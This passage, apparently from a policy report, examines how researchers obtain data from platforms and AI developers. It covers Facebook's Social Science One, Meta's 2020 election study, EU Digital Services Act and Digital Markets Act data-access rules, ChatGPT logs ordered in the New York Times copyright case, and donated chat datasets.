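According to the Health Care Cost Institute's *Assessing the Long Term Viability of Data Platforms for Research*, most data in health services research come from the daily operations of insurers and health care providers. An insurer can therefore stop sharing its data with researchers without disrupting its own business, and an AI developer can do the same with its logs.

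### Facebook's promise to Social Science One

Facebook announced a research partnership in April 2018, a few weeks after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford designed the partnership and founded Social Science One to run it.

Their plan split the academics into two groups. A commission of senior scholars would choose the topics and datasets. Its members could see confidential information about what Facebook held, but gave up the right to publish what they learned that way. Other researchers would apply to use the data and could publish without Facebook's approval. Silicon Republic's *Facebook receives deadline to provide researchers with data* reports that foundations including the Omidyar Network, the Democracy Fund and the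 Charles Koch Foundation paid for the research. The Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit, managed the grants. According to Social Science Space's *SSRC, Social Science One Name Social Media Research Grantees* (2019), an international group of peer reviewers picked the first recipients without input from Facebook.

Facebook therefore had little control over the money, the choice of researchers or their papers, but it still held all the data. It had promised figures on the web links that people shared, including what kinds of people had seen and clicked on them. By August 2019 it had not delivered them in full, and the funders set a deadline of 30 September. They recommended winding the project down if Facebook missed it, according to the *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (Nelson, 2019).

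This threat was weak because the foundations' money went to the researchers, so Facebook stood to lose some credibility but no income. The council also did not want to punish the researchers, so it promised to pay their grants in full whether or not the data arrived. In a joint reply with Facebook, Social Science One thanked the funders for their help over a "planned one year term" and said that Facebook would go on providing access.

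After the deadline passed, the project's European advisers and co-chairs complained in December that scholars had received only a "URL light" dataset of very little scientific value. Social Science One's *Public statement from the Co-Chairs and European Advisory Committee* (2019) acknowledged important progress over 18 months, but said Facebook had not provided "anything approaching adequate data access". The foundations declined to extend their support. One of them, the Hewlett Foundation, blamed "technical and legal complexities".

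In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty to settle US privacy charges, so its lawyers had good reason to worry about giving academics detailed records. But the company could also cite privacy to delay sharing the data for as long as it liked, because nobody outside could tell how much delay was necessary.

### The noise and the missing users

Facebook released the full dataset in February 2020, nearly two years after the announcement and after the funders had left. It covered about 38 million links that users had shared publicly at least about 100 times. For each link it gave counts of views, clicks and shares, broken down by country, month, age and gender. Facebook added random noise to these counts to satisfy a form of differential privacy.

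The noise mattered a good deal for small groups, and it could also distort the relationships between variables. Suppose a researcher wants to know how strongly views of a link predict some outcome, but has only the noisy count of views. If the true counts have variance V and the noise has variance σ², the estimated slope shrinks on average to

estimated slope = true slope × V / (V + σ²)

Facebook added noise to the counts it shared with researchers. If the noise varies as much as the true counts, a relationship between the counts and another variable will look half as strong as it is. Facebook disclosed how much noise it had added, so researchers could calculate the noise's variance, σ², and correct for it, though their estimates would be less precise.

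Researchers had no remedy for a mistake they didn't know about. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that the dataset did not match figures Facebook had published elsewhere. The company had left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not infer. Researchers had been drawing conclusions about the whole country from people who were probably much more interested in politics than average. The host of Reimagining the Internet's *Does Facebook change your politics?* observed that academics discovered the problem only through their own research.

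The omission seems to have been an accident, but a deliberate one could have gone unnoticed for just as long. Giglietto found it by comparing the data with a second set of numbers that Facebook had published. A steward of AI logs could check its copy the same way if developers had to publish basic totals, such as monthly users and conversations by country.

### The 2020 election study

By then Facebook, now called Meta, was working with academics in a different way. Facebook (2020) announced a study of how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's American election. Its outside leaders were Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University. King and Persily had recommended them, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*. Stroud and Tucker chose 15 more academics, mainly from Social Science One. Meta could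 not veto their choices, but it already knew most of the candidates.

One experiment tested what happens when people see the newest posts first instead of posts ranked by an algorithm. It worked roughly like this:

1. The academics proposed the question, and Meta checked whether the study was legal, feasible and safe for users' privacy.
2. Both teams wrote an analysis plan, which they registered on a date-stamped website before seeing any results. They kept it private during the study and made it public later.
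3. Meta recruited users who agreed to take part and changed the feeds of a random group. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed the participants.
4. Meta's staff turned the raw records into tables and ran most of the first analyses. The academics checked the code, watched over shared screens and, where possible, repeated the work on de-identified data inside Meta's system.
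5. The academics wrote the paper and had the final say. Meta could ask for changes only to protect confidential or personal information.

The academics took no money from Meta, although the company paid the costs of the research. They appointed Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, as an independent rapporteur to observe and report on the process. Wagner observed more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews.

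The first four papers appeared in July 2023. People who saw the newest posts first spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change over three months. Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout".

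### Independence by permission

Wagner disagreed. Although the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, Wagner argued, the researchers had "independence by permission", meaning they could do only what Meta allowed. *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023) includes Wagner's explanation of what this meant in practice.

Meta would not let the academics invent new features and test whether these reduced polarisation. They could only switch off existing features or change them in ways Meta accepted. They also could not work with users' raw data unless they became temporary employees of the company, which they declined to do to avoid a financial tie.

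The academics also had to know what to ask for. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. The academics once asked for network data, which shows who followed whom, and Meta refused. After the journal accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said they could have used network data, since another team on the project was doing so. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

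The order of the papers may have helped Meta too. Its researchers expected the experiments to find the smallest effects, and recommended finishing them first. This led to headlines suggesting that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. The recommendation could have been innocent, since experiments are quicker to analyse than a map of all the news on Facebook, but the academics had to rely on Meta's estimates of how long each paper would take.

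Meta's public relations staff were harder to control than its researchers. They wanted to release a statement by Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, before the papers came out. Stroud and Tucker objected strongly, and Meta waited. Wagner and the journal *Science* both thought Clegg's interpretation went further than the findings. The agreement prevented Meta from editing the papers but didn't restrict how the company described them.

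For the academics, the alternative was to do no such experiments. Stroud told Reimagining the Internet that testing whether an algorithm causes an effect requires changing the algorithm, which only Meta could do. The company had given the academics plenty of latitude within the subject of the 2020 election. Their public analysis plans let anyone check that they had not changed their questions to suit the answers, and they had expected to find some effects on attitudes. Some results were also unflattering to Meta, including a finding that political segregation was between 0.3 and 0.55 for political news on Facebook, compared with about 0.1 on the same scale for people's general web browsing. Tucker told Times Higher Education that the findings were a "huge illustration" of why platforms should share data.

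Stroud accepts that such research happens only when a company wants it, and that far more companies have refused than agreed. Wagner accepts that the academics could not have done these studies any other way. They disagree mainly about whether others should copy the arrangement, and Wagner has the better case there. One of the main safeguards was that the academics refused Meta's money, and few researchers outside wealthy American universities could afford to work for years without payment.

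### The changes that nobody reported

A year later, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) found a problem that neither the public plans nor Wagner's 500 hours of observation had revealed. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, they reported that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its feed around the election, partly to reduce misinformation about voter fraud. The paper on the newest-first feed compared that feed with Meta's normal algorithm but did not report these changes, which altered the algorithm for much of the experiment.

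The paper had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower under the algorithm than in the newest-first feed. Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the untrustworthy share of the news all users saw fell by about 24% after election day. As a rough illustration, if the emergency measures caused that whole drop and applied for the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days, the share under the algorithm would still have been about 32% lower without them.

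The true figure could be higher or lower. Bagchi and colleagues defined untrustworthy sources differently, and a surge of misinformation after the election might have hidden part of the effect of Meta's measures. The experiment is still a fair test of the two feeds as they were in late 2020, because Meta assigned people to them at random, but it is a poor guide to what the algorithm does in an ordinary month.

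Bagchi and colleagues discovered this using the dataset that Facebook had released through Social Science One. Meta did not oversee or review their work. The dataset had arrived late and contained noise, and at first it was missing half the American users. It still let outsiders check a study in which the company had controlled the raw data. Meta has not updated the dataset since 2022.

The election study is still producing papers. The Annenberg School for Communication's *New Studies Investigate Exposure to Misinformation and Deceptive Online Networks* reported on two more in October 2026, six years after the election. By the time the first results came out, Instagram had already moved heavily towards algorithmic recommendations, and Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, called the study "already historical". Similar delays would be a bigger problem for research on AI products,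 which change faster.

### From Michigan to Meta's own servers

No company has repeated the election study on the same scale, and some want to keep the part of it that Wagner criticised. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that, in meetings about European research access, several platforms were reluctant to share data directly. One suggestion was that researchers state their hypotheses and let the platforms test them. Marsh sees the same risk in AI companies' partnerships with academics, such as OpenAI's with researchers at Harvard and Duke.

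Smaller collaborations with Meta have come with tight limits. In one, run with the Center for Open Science, four selected laboratories would receive data about teenage users but could not ask what content those teenagers had seen. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) calls this "performative collaboration", meaning it serves the company's practical goals more than the quality of the research. Whatever Meta's motives, excluding this content makes a study of harm to teenagers much weaker, because the content may have caused the harm.

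Researchers have also found ways to run some experiments without a platform's permission. In 2025 a team changed the order of posts on X with a browser extension that volunteers had installed. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from Tucker's research centre, welcomed this as a way to avoid relying on a platform's cooperation. The method partly answers Stroud's argument that only the company can alter a feed. But browser extensions don't work in the phone apps that most people use, and researchers have to recruit volunteers to install them.

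For most researchers, the main route to Meta's data is now the Meta Content Library, a searchable collection of public posts. Meta opened it widely in November 2023 and in 2024 closed CrowdTangle, an older tool for tracking public posts, despite pleas from researchers and journalists. The library includes posts from Facebook pages and groups and from Instagram's business and creator accounts, according to ICPSR, a social science data archive at the University of Michigan. It doesn't include private messages, which are the closest equivalent to a conversation with a chatbot.

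At first, the Michigan archive reviewed applications, and researchers who wanted to analyse the data with their own code did so on its secure computers. Engadget's *Meta’s Content Library provides researchers with digital ‘clean room’ for data access* reported at the launch that access was free. Meta later offered its own secure system as an alternative. SOMAR (2026), the archive's social media division, told its users that all applications moved to Meta's website on 8 December 2025.

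Meta still leaves the choice of applicants to the CASD, a French secure data centre that reviews them independently, according to Meta's application guide. But researchers now have a financial reason to work on Meta's computers. SOMAR announced that it would start charging $371 a month in early 2026, plus $1,000 for new users, so a new user's first full year would cost $5,452. Meta promises in *Get access* that its own system is free.

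The fees may reflect Michigan's costs, which Meta can absorb much more easily, but they still draw researchers away from the independent host. A company that runs the computers could in principle see which searches its critics make, and could change or close the system whenever it likes. The archived data from the 2020 election study is still available only through Michigan, according to the SOMAR application guide.

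The library may not meet Meta's legal duties in Europe. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were failing to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). On 30 November 2026 the Commission made a set of commitments by Meta legally binding, but its announcement covers users' reports of illegal content and their appeals, and does not mention research.

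### Whether another legal form would have helped

UnitedHealthcare used the simplest means of control when it stopped supplying data. The Health Care Cost Institute was already an independent non-profit with its own copy of the data, and turning it into a trust or a cooperative would not have obliged United to send another year of claims. A contract requiring several years' notice would at least have given the institute time to find a replacement. Legislation could go further, and several American states require insurers to send claims to public databases. But in 2016 the Supreme Court ruled that Vermont could not impose this on health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover more than half of workers with insurance from their jobs. A state law on AI logs could also be blocked if it conflicted with federal law.

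At Social Science One, Facebook controlled which data it delivered and when. The founders had handled appointments, funding and publication well, so a different kind of board would have added little. They needed an enforceable promise from Facebook that named the fields, the users covered and the delivery date, with a penalty large enough to matter to the company. Facebook might have refused to sign because of its legal worries. A law that required the disclosure and set the privacy conditions would have removed the legal uncertainty and Facebook's excuse for withholding data.

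In the election study, Meta influenced the research by choosing the data and setting the rules of access. It also paid for the research, though there is no sign that it used the money to change a finding. The contract kept Meta from rewriting the papers, which shows that an agreement can prevent one kind of influence and leave others in place. A trust that held a copy of the records could have let the academics explore the network data and choose their own order of work. The trust could not have run the experiments, because those needed Meta to change the participants' feeds.

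A copy of the records would not necessarily have revealed the 63 emergency changes either, and most of their exact dates and effects are still not public. AI developers also adjust safety filters and hidden instructions without releasing a new model, so a steward's contract would need to require a dated list of such changes, including temporary ones. Otherwise researchers could credit a model with good behaviour that came from a change the developer made only for the month of the study.

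## Access to logs compelled by regulators and courts

Meta could refuse to give the academics its network data because no law entitled them to it. In the EU, the Digital Services Act now entitles approved researchers to data from the largest platforms, and the Digital Markets Act requires Google to share search records with its competitors. In the United States, news publishers suing OpenAI have won court orders for millions of ChatGPT logs. A company can contest these demands but can't ignore them. Of the three, only the Digital Services Act has much to do with monitoring harm.

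### How a request under the Digital Services Act works

The Act's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. Under Article 40, researchers can ask such a company for data it doesn't publish. They must be studying a systemic risk in the EU, such as damage to elections or public health, or checking whether the company's measures against such a risk are effective.

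Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, an authority that helps to enforce the Act. Suppose researchers at a Dutch university want data from TikTok, whose European base is in Ireland:

1. The researchers apply through an EU portal. They may send the application to the Dutch coordinator, which gives an opinion, but the Irish coordinator makes the decision.
2. The Irish coordinator has 80 working days to decide. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to keep the data secure, show that they need the data and the period requested, study a risk that the Act covers, and promise to publish their results free of charge.
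3. If they meet all seven conditions, they become vetted researchers for that project, and the coordinator sends TikTok a request with a deadline.
4. TikTok has 15 days to ask for an amendment. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously weaken its security or expose confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator has 15 days to rule on it.
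5. If TikTok still disagrees, it can ask for mediation with the coordinator.

TikTok therefore has no right to refuse a study because it looks hostile, or to choose a friendlier team. For AI, the trade-secret ground is the most likely to cause problems. A developer could apply it to hidden instructions and safety filters, which researchers need to know about to interpret the logs.

### The first applications

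Goanta and Iamnitchi describe in *If at first you don't succeed* how their own application failed. Their team of three applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. They wanted to study whether paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had unfairly promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Commission was already investigating TikTok over that election, and two of the team had taken part in a pilot of the procedure.

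The Irish coordinator refused the request on 19 February 2026, finding that it failed five of the seven conditions. The researchers worked full time at two Dutch universities but had not proved it, because their documents were not in an official language of Ireland. The coordinator also wanted more evidence of their independence and data security, a better justification for the data and dates requested, and a clearer account of how they would publish results without exposing anyone. The request seems to have met only the conditions on funding and the purpose of the research.

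The missing translation is easy to fix, but the security plan is a bigger problem because it followed standards that had been accepted for several research grants. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure that the whole university undertakes, including its lawyers, security staff and data protection officer. Two universities applying together may also need a contract that settles who is liable for a leak. A steward with its own lawyers and secure computers could do much of this work once for many teams.

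By 19 May 2026 the coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most asked for data from social media platforms, and AI features were among the subjects. The coordinators assess applications, but the Commission enforces the duty to provide data. It has already fined X in connection with the separate duty to give researchers public data.

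At least one application has succeeded. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch now has vetted access to Google data, whereas the companies had been free to refuse its earlier request about German elections. AlgorithmWatch is investigating whether the AI Overviews at the top of search results take readers away from news sites.

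### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT, whose search function has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, as a very large online search engine. From January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo independent audits and answer requests from vetted researchers. Researchers without vetted status, including those at non-profits, will also have a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. That right is much less useful for a chatbot than for a social network, because most conversations are private.

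The Act defines a search engine as a service that can search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT searches the web to answer some questions but not others, so it is unclear how much of the service the designation covers. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and its decision does not appear to separate the two functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its messaging.

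They also see an argument for covering ordinary chat. OpenAI has to assess risks from its service and any "related systems", which could include the chat function. Even if that argument fails, the model behind the chat function also selects, ranks and cites the sources in search answers, so researchers could still ask how OpenAI designed the model and what the model does with those sources.

This dispute affects which conversations safety researchers could examine. Someone who asks ChatGPT for the date of an election will probably trigger a web search, but a teenager who confides in it may never do so. If the Act covers only search, researchers could examine the first conversation but perhaps not the second, even though the Act addresses risks to mental well-being. The argument for covering more than search is stronger for conversations that include at least one search than for those with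 none, because nobody can judge an answer properly without the messages that led to it.

OpenAI also decides when ChatGPT searches. If an update made it search half as often, the number of conversations covered by a narrow reading of the law would fall sharply, even if people used ChatGPT in the same way. A researcher comparing two months would need to know about the update.

The procedure is too slow to catch a fault soon after a release. A team that applied in early January 2027 could wait until about May for a decision, and into June if OpenAI asked for an amendment. OpenAI's European company is based in Ireland, as are most of the very large platforms, so these applications would join the same coordinator's queue.

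### Google's two thresholds

The Digital Markets Act aims instead to help smaller companies compete with the largest ones. Article 6(11) requires Google to offer other search engines data on what people search for, which results they see and what they click. Google must offer the data on fair terms and anonymise any personal data first.

Google opened a licensing programme in March 2024 and protected users with two frequency thresholds. PPC Land, a digital marketing news site, describes the thresholds based on the Commission's July 2026 decision. Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. It released figures on a result only if at least five signed-in users in one country had seen it on the same type of device that quarter. If fewer than five had, Google combined data across device types and then across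 countries to try to reach five.

The thresholds removed 90–100% of distinct queries but only 30–40% of total searches, because a few popular queries, such as the names of well-known websites, account for much of the traffic, while most queries are rare. Of all the distinct queries typed worldwide over 13 months, 80–90% came from only one user each, so even a threshold of two users would have removed most of them.

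Rival search engines wanted data on rare queries because they already knew how to answer popular ones. DuckDuckGo complained that more than 99% of distinct queries were missing, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* (2026), and the Czech search engine Seznam estimated that only 2% of the unique data would be productive. The data were four and a half months old on average, and three months of data cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million. The programme attracted one licensee, which bought only a small sample.

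### What the Commission changed

On 16 July 2026 the Commission told Google in detail how to comply. The decision is binding but imposes no fine, because it specifies what the law requires without ruling on whether Google broke it.

| | Google's programme | The Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Test for a query | At least 30 signed-in users typed the identical text | More than 50 signed-in users searched for each word, name or address in it |
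| Unique queries that the test removes | 90–100% | 10–20% |
| Limit on length | None | Removes the longest 5% of unique queries in each language |
| Form of the data | Quarterly totals | Records of individual searches, released daily |
| Delay | 4.5 months on average | At least seven days |
| Location | Country | Regions of roughly 150,000–800,000 people |
| AI chatbots | Excluded | Eligible if they offer web search |
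| Price | €1.50–€9 per thousand queries | Google's extra costs plus a limited return, with some exceptions |

Suppose one person searches for "blue rash after hiking in wet boots". Google's programme would have dropped the query because nobody else typed the same words. The new test would keep it because many people have used each word separately. If the person added a home address, Google would have to delete the whole record, since fewer than 50 people are likely to have searched for that address.

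Google must also remove account names, IP addresses and the exact time of each search. Each record must belong to a group of at least 1,000 signed-in users who searched that day with the same language, region and type of device. If the group is too small, Google reports only the country, and if that group is also too small, it deletes the record. Google may link at most three searches by the same person, and only when one clearly refines another, so nobody receives a search history like Thelma Arnold's.

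Contracts and audits are meant to deal with the remaining risk. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains that companies may use the data only to improve search, in a sealed-off system where they can't combine it with other data. They may not train general-purpose AI models on it or try to identify anyone. An independent auditor must approve their safeguards before they receive any data, check again within six months, and then check every year. Recipients must delete the data after 13 months.

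These rules exclude researchers. An applicant must run a search engine with at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU, so a university, a consumer group or a steward could not qualify. A company that did qualify could not lawfully use the data to study harm.

### Why the method would not suit chats

Testing each word for rarity works for searches because they are short. As a rough illustration, suppose each word independently has a 1% chance of being rare enough to trigger deletion. A five-word search would be kept about 95% of the time (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95), but a 300-word conversation would be kept only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Real words are not independent, but a long conversation still has many more chances to include a surname, a typing error or an unusual illness.

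The length limit would delete many of the rest. In English it is somewhere between 50 and 75 characters, and "Help me write to my landlord about mould in the bathroom" has 56. A regulator could set a higher limit for chats, but the more people wrote, the more often their chats would still fail the word test.

The Commission's decision makes Google share only the first query of each session in AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions. The Commission considers Gemini, Google's chatbot, a way of using Google Search, but has left it out for now and wants further talks about how to share its data. An auditor using this dataset would therefore see no conversation beyond its first query.

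Removing only the rare words, instead of the whole record, would preserve more of each chat, but the long text that remains may identify its author in other ways, as the scientists' interviews with Anthropic's AI did. The Commission could accept record-level release partly because a single short search reveals much less about the person who typed it.

### Google's objections

Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* objected that the decision would expose private searches to unfamiliar companies without adequate anonymisation and without users' knowledge or consent. The point about consent is fair, because the law does not require users' consent. The Commission answers that the searchers will be anonymous. But it does not require Google to hide the identities of other people they search for, so the files will still contain personal data, and privacy law will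 still apply to whoever receives them.

The argument about anonymity began with the draft rules. In April 2026 Google said its security team had linked searches to named users in less than two hours, sometimes revealing sensitive details such as a pregnancy. The Commission replied that Google had spent at least two months on its tests, used 10 to 15 engineers and outside experts, looked for the worst cases, and ignored the contracts and security controls that would restrict a real recipient. The Commission uses a more lenient standard, which asks whether an attacker has a significant chance of finding a chosen person's searches or naming the author of a random one, or could identify large numbers of people by fairly simple methods.

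Google's examples do not show how common such cases are, but some were serious enough to change the rules. PPC Land's *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals* covers an account by Damien Desfontaines, a privacy engineer who used to lead Google's anonymisation consulting team and whom the Commission paid for advice on the case. Desfontaines says most of Google's findings fell within the accepted level of risk, but acknowledges that some did not. The final rules raise the required number of people with the same language, location and device from 50 in the draft to 1,000, and use larger regions.

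The Commission's tests also had weaknesses. Its experts tried to work out which separate searches came from the same person. For very similar searches in groups of 5,000, their report gave a success rate of 20% instead of the correct figure of about 50%. Google noticed the mistake, which the Commission called clerical. The experts did only about as well as guessing when they tried to link dissimilar searches, which would be necessary to build a profile of someone's life.

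MediaLaws' *Search data privacy and the limits of heuristics* criticised the draft for relying on rules of thumb when mathematical guarantees exist. The group of 1,000 provides such a guarantee only for language, location and device, so the wording of a search can still identify someone. Desfontaines thought differential privacy, a stronger guarantee, was largely incompatible with making the data useful.

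Google's doubts about the contracts are better founded. It argued that neither it nor the Commission could reliably detect a recipient who secretly identified people. UK Biobank also had contracts with approved institutions, and participants' records still appeared for sale. The new rules are stricter, with a log of every access and yearly audits, but the auditors may still miss an employee who looks up a neighbour.

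### Lobbying, delays and the court case

The decision describes how Google tried to influence the public consultation on the draft. According to PPC Land, the company contacted more than 60 outside parties, including privacy academics, think tanks and trade associations. It sent at least 15 of them a leaflet saying the data would be released "in the wild", although only audited search engines would receive it. At least 30 of those contacted then wrote to the Commission, mostly with views similar to Google's. At least 18 respondents had a recent link with the company through funding, membership or employment, and Google confirmed it had paid several for taking part.

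The Commission called the materials "partial, distorted and biased", but says it judged every submission on its merits. A respondent with a link to Google may sincerely hold the same view. Stewards face a similar risk, because a developer can fund the experts who advise on privacy rules even if it has no seat on the steward's board. A duty to disclose such payments would be a simple precaution.

The Commission can fine Google, but it still had trouble getting data from the company. In March 2025 it asked for one week of Irish searches to test Google's anonymisation. It got access in July, found inconsistencies, and received a corrected set in September. In 2026 its experts requested data on 11 February but could not use it properly until 8 April, partly because of problems with the system Google had set up for them. At one point Google told the Commission that the system had no room for more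 user accounts. Google said it had built the system for an earlier request and never meant it for privacy tests.

After this experience, the Commission rejected a proposal that rivals work with the data only inside a system hosted by Google. It also rejected Google's idea of separate datasets for particular uses, because Google would have decided which uses to support and rivals would have had to tell it their plans. A researcher with query access to a developer's servers has much the same problem.

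Google appealed to the EU's General Court in September 2026. It also asked the court to suspend the order during the case, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). The court seems not to have ruled on that request by early December. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, reports that companies that break the Digital Markets Act risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide annual revenue, or 20% for repeated breaches.

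In the meantime, Google has reopened its programme under the new rules. It said eligible companies could start requesting samples on 16 November, and it is due to start sharing the full data in January 2027, almost three years after the duty took effect.

### The ChatGPT logs in the copyright case

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers brought similar cases. They argue that OpenAI used their articles without permission and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces them. They needed real conversations to find out how often ChatGPT does this.

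The publishers wanted 120 million conversations but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The sample is random and covers consumer use of ChatGPT from December 2022 to November 2024, excluding business accounts. Each log is a whole conversation, which may contain many questions and answers.

OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations related to the publishers' work. It argued that more than 99.99% of the logs were irrelevant to the case, and that producing them would invade the privacy of people not involved in it. In November 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample in de-identified form. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The court later ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs as well.

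Wang reasoned that even conversations without copied articles could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence, which depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for. Similarly, a safety auditor needs the ordinary conversations to calculate the rate of harmful answers, because a thousand of them could come from a sample of ten thousand conversations or ten million. OpenAI's proposal would also have let the company decide which search terms counted as a match.

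The court relied on several protections for users. The sample was a tiny fraction of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI held. OpenAI removed identifying details from it, and a protective order restricts the material to people working on the case, who may not publish the chats or use them for any other purpose. Stein also rejected a comparison with secretly recorded phone calls, because users had chosen to send their messages to OpenAI.

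That last point might not convince users, because they did not choose to send their messages to a newspaper's lawyers. De-identification is unreliable for whole conversations, so the protective order, which limits who can try to recognise users, probably protects them more than removing names does.

Wang's earlier order, from May 2025, was harder on users because it made OpenAI keep conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September. A steward with a legal right to complete logs would face the same conflict between keeping records and honoring deletion requests, since people may especially want to delete the conversations that an investigator most wants to see.

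The sample is large enough to be useful for studying rare events. By the 3/n rule, finding no case of a harm among 20 million random conversations would imply at most about 180 cases in 1.2 billion. This bound covers only the conversations from which OpenAI drew the sample, which presumably exclude those that users deleted before the May 2025 order. The lawyers also have no permission to look for harms unrelated to the case.

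### The three powers compared

| | Digital Services Act | Digital Markets Act | Copyright case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The data that a project can justify | Google searches in the European Economic Area, minus those the filters remove | A random sample of 20 million conversations, and 88 million output logs |
| Permitted purpose | Research on systemic risks in the EU | Improving search engines | The lawsuit |
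| Speed | 80 working days for a decision, plus any amendments | Almost three years from the duty to the planned delivery | About two years from the first lawsuit to the order that Stein upheld |
| Privacy | Security conditions for each project | Filters, contracts and audits | De-identification and a protective order |
| Who sets the anonymisation rules | The coordinator, for each request | The Commission | The court and the parties |

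Anyone monitoring AI would want a sample like the one in the copyright case, provided for the purpose set out in the Digital Services Act. In principle, a vetted researcher could ask for a large random sample of ChatGPT conversations, but would have to show that the project needed that many, and the question about ordinary chat would have to be resolved in the researcher's favor. Google's search data are by far the most frequent and detailed, but they would be the least useful because they contain no conversations and safety researchers may not use them.

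The company prepares the data in all three cases, whoever sets the rules. Google runs the filters on its searches, and OpenAI removed the identifying details from its logs. Legal penalties make deliberate omissions riskier, but the inconsistencies in the Irish data show that someone still has to check what companies hand over. The Commission's decision helps by requiring Google to tell recipients every quarter what share of queries each filter removed or altered, so a sudden jump would stand out.

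### What a steward could still do

Regulators and courts can force an unwilling developer to hand over data, which no trust deed or cooperative rulebook can do. But compelled access does not create a lasting archive. Vetted researchers receive data for one project and can't pass it on, search engines have to delete the data they receive after 13 months, and the publishers' lawyers may use the ChatGPT logs only in court. A researcher who wanted to compare how four years of models had treated suicidal users would find no body allowed to keep the records.

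A steward could also reduce the number of copies of the data. The Commission wouldn't make rivals depend on Google's computers, so Google must send the data to every company that qualifies. An independent host could have held the data instead. Researchers could work on one secure system, as they do at ICES, and the developer wouldn't see their questions. A steward could offer such a system now for requests under the Digital Services Act, if coordinators accepted it as secure.

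The need for a steward is less clear when a regulator can do the work itself. The Commission can demand data from designated companies, and from January 2027 it can do so to check whether OpenAI is meeting its duties. A regulator can also investigate sooner than an outside team that has to wait 80 working days for approval. But many people would not want a public authority to keep a standing archive of their chats. The Commission can also neglect a risk for political reasons or for lack of staff, and independent researchers are a check on it as well as on the company.

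A steward would probably need new legislation to become a permanent recipient of logs, because Article 40 grants access to named researchers for a particular project. The new law could name the steward, list the fields that developers must supply and let the steward draw its own random sample.

Legislators would also have to decide who could compel the steward to hand over data. The news publishers spent months fighting OpenAI for a sample of its logs. If an independent archive of ChatGPT conversations had existed, the publishers would have had good reason to ask a court for it too, and so would the police or a parent in a custody dispute. Without legal protection against such requests, a steward could make people's chats easier to obtain than they are now.

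## AI conversations collected independently of developers

Researchers who can't get a developer's logs can ask users for their conversations instead. They have offered free access to a chatbot in exchange for the chats, run websites where people compare models, paid panels to export their chat histories, and collected donated transcripts. A developer cannot choose which of these conversations the researchers see or delay what they publish. But participation is voluntary, so each collection over-represents the people and chats its method attracts.

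### Free access in exchange for chats

WildChat is a dataset of conversations from a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, publishes them for anyone to download. Users had to agree twice to the collection and release of their chats, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026). The first large release has 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and a later version, WildChat-4.8M, continues to July 2025.

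The chatbot was on Hugging Face, where AI developers share models and data, so its users were probably more technical than average. WildChat includes little about them beyond a scrambled internet address and an estimated region, so researchers can't tell which users were teenagers.

People may write differently when they know that strangers might read their chats, which *ShareChat* (2025) calls observer bias. To avoid this, it gathers 142,808 conversations from links that people had made public after using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok or Perplexity. This probably introduces a different bias, since people tend to post chats that are funny, impressive or alarming. People who post links also haven't agreed to take part in research.

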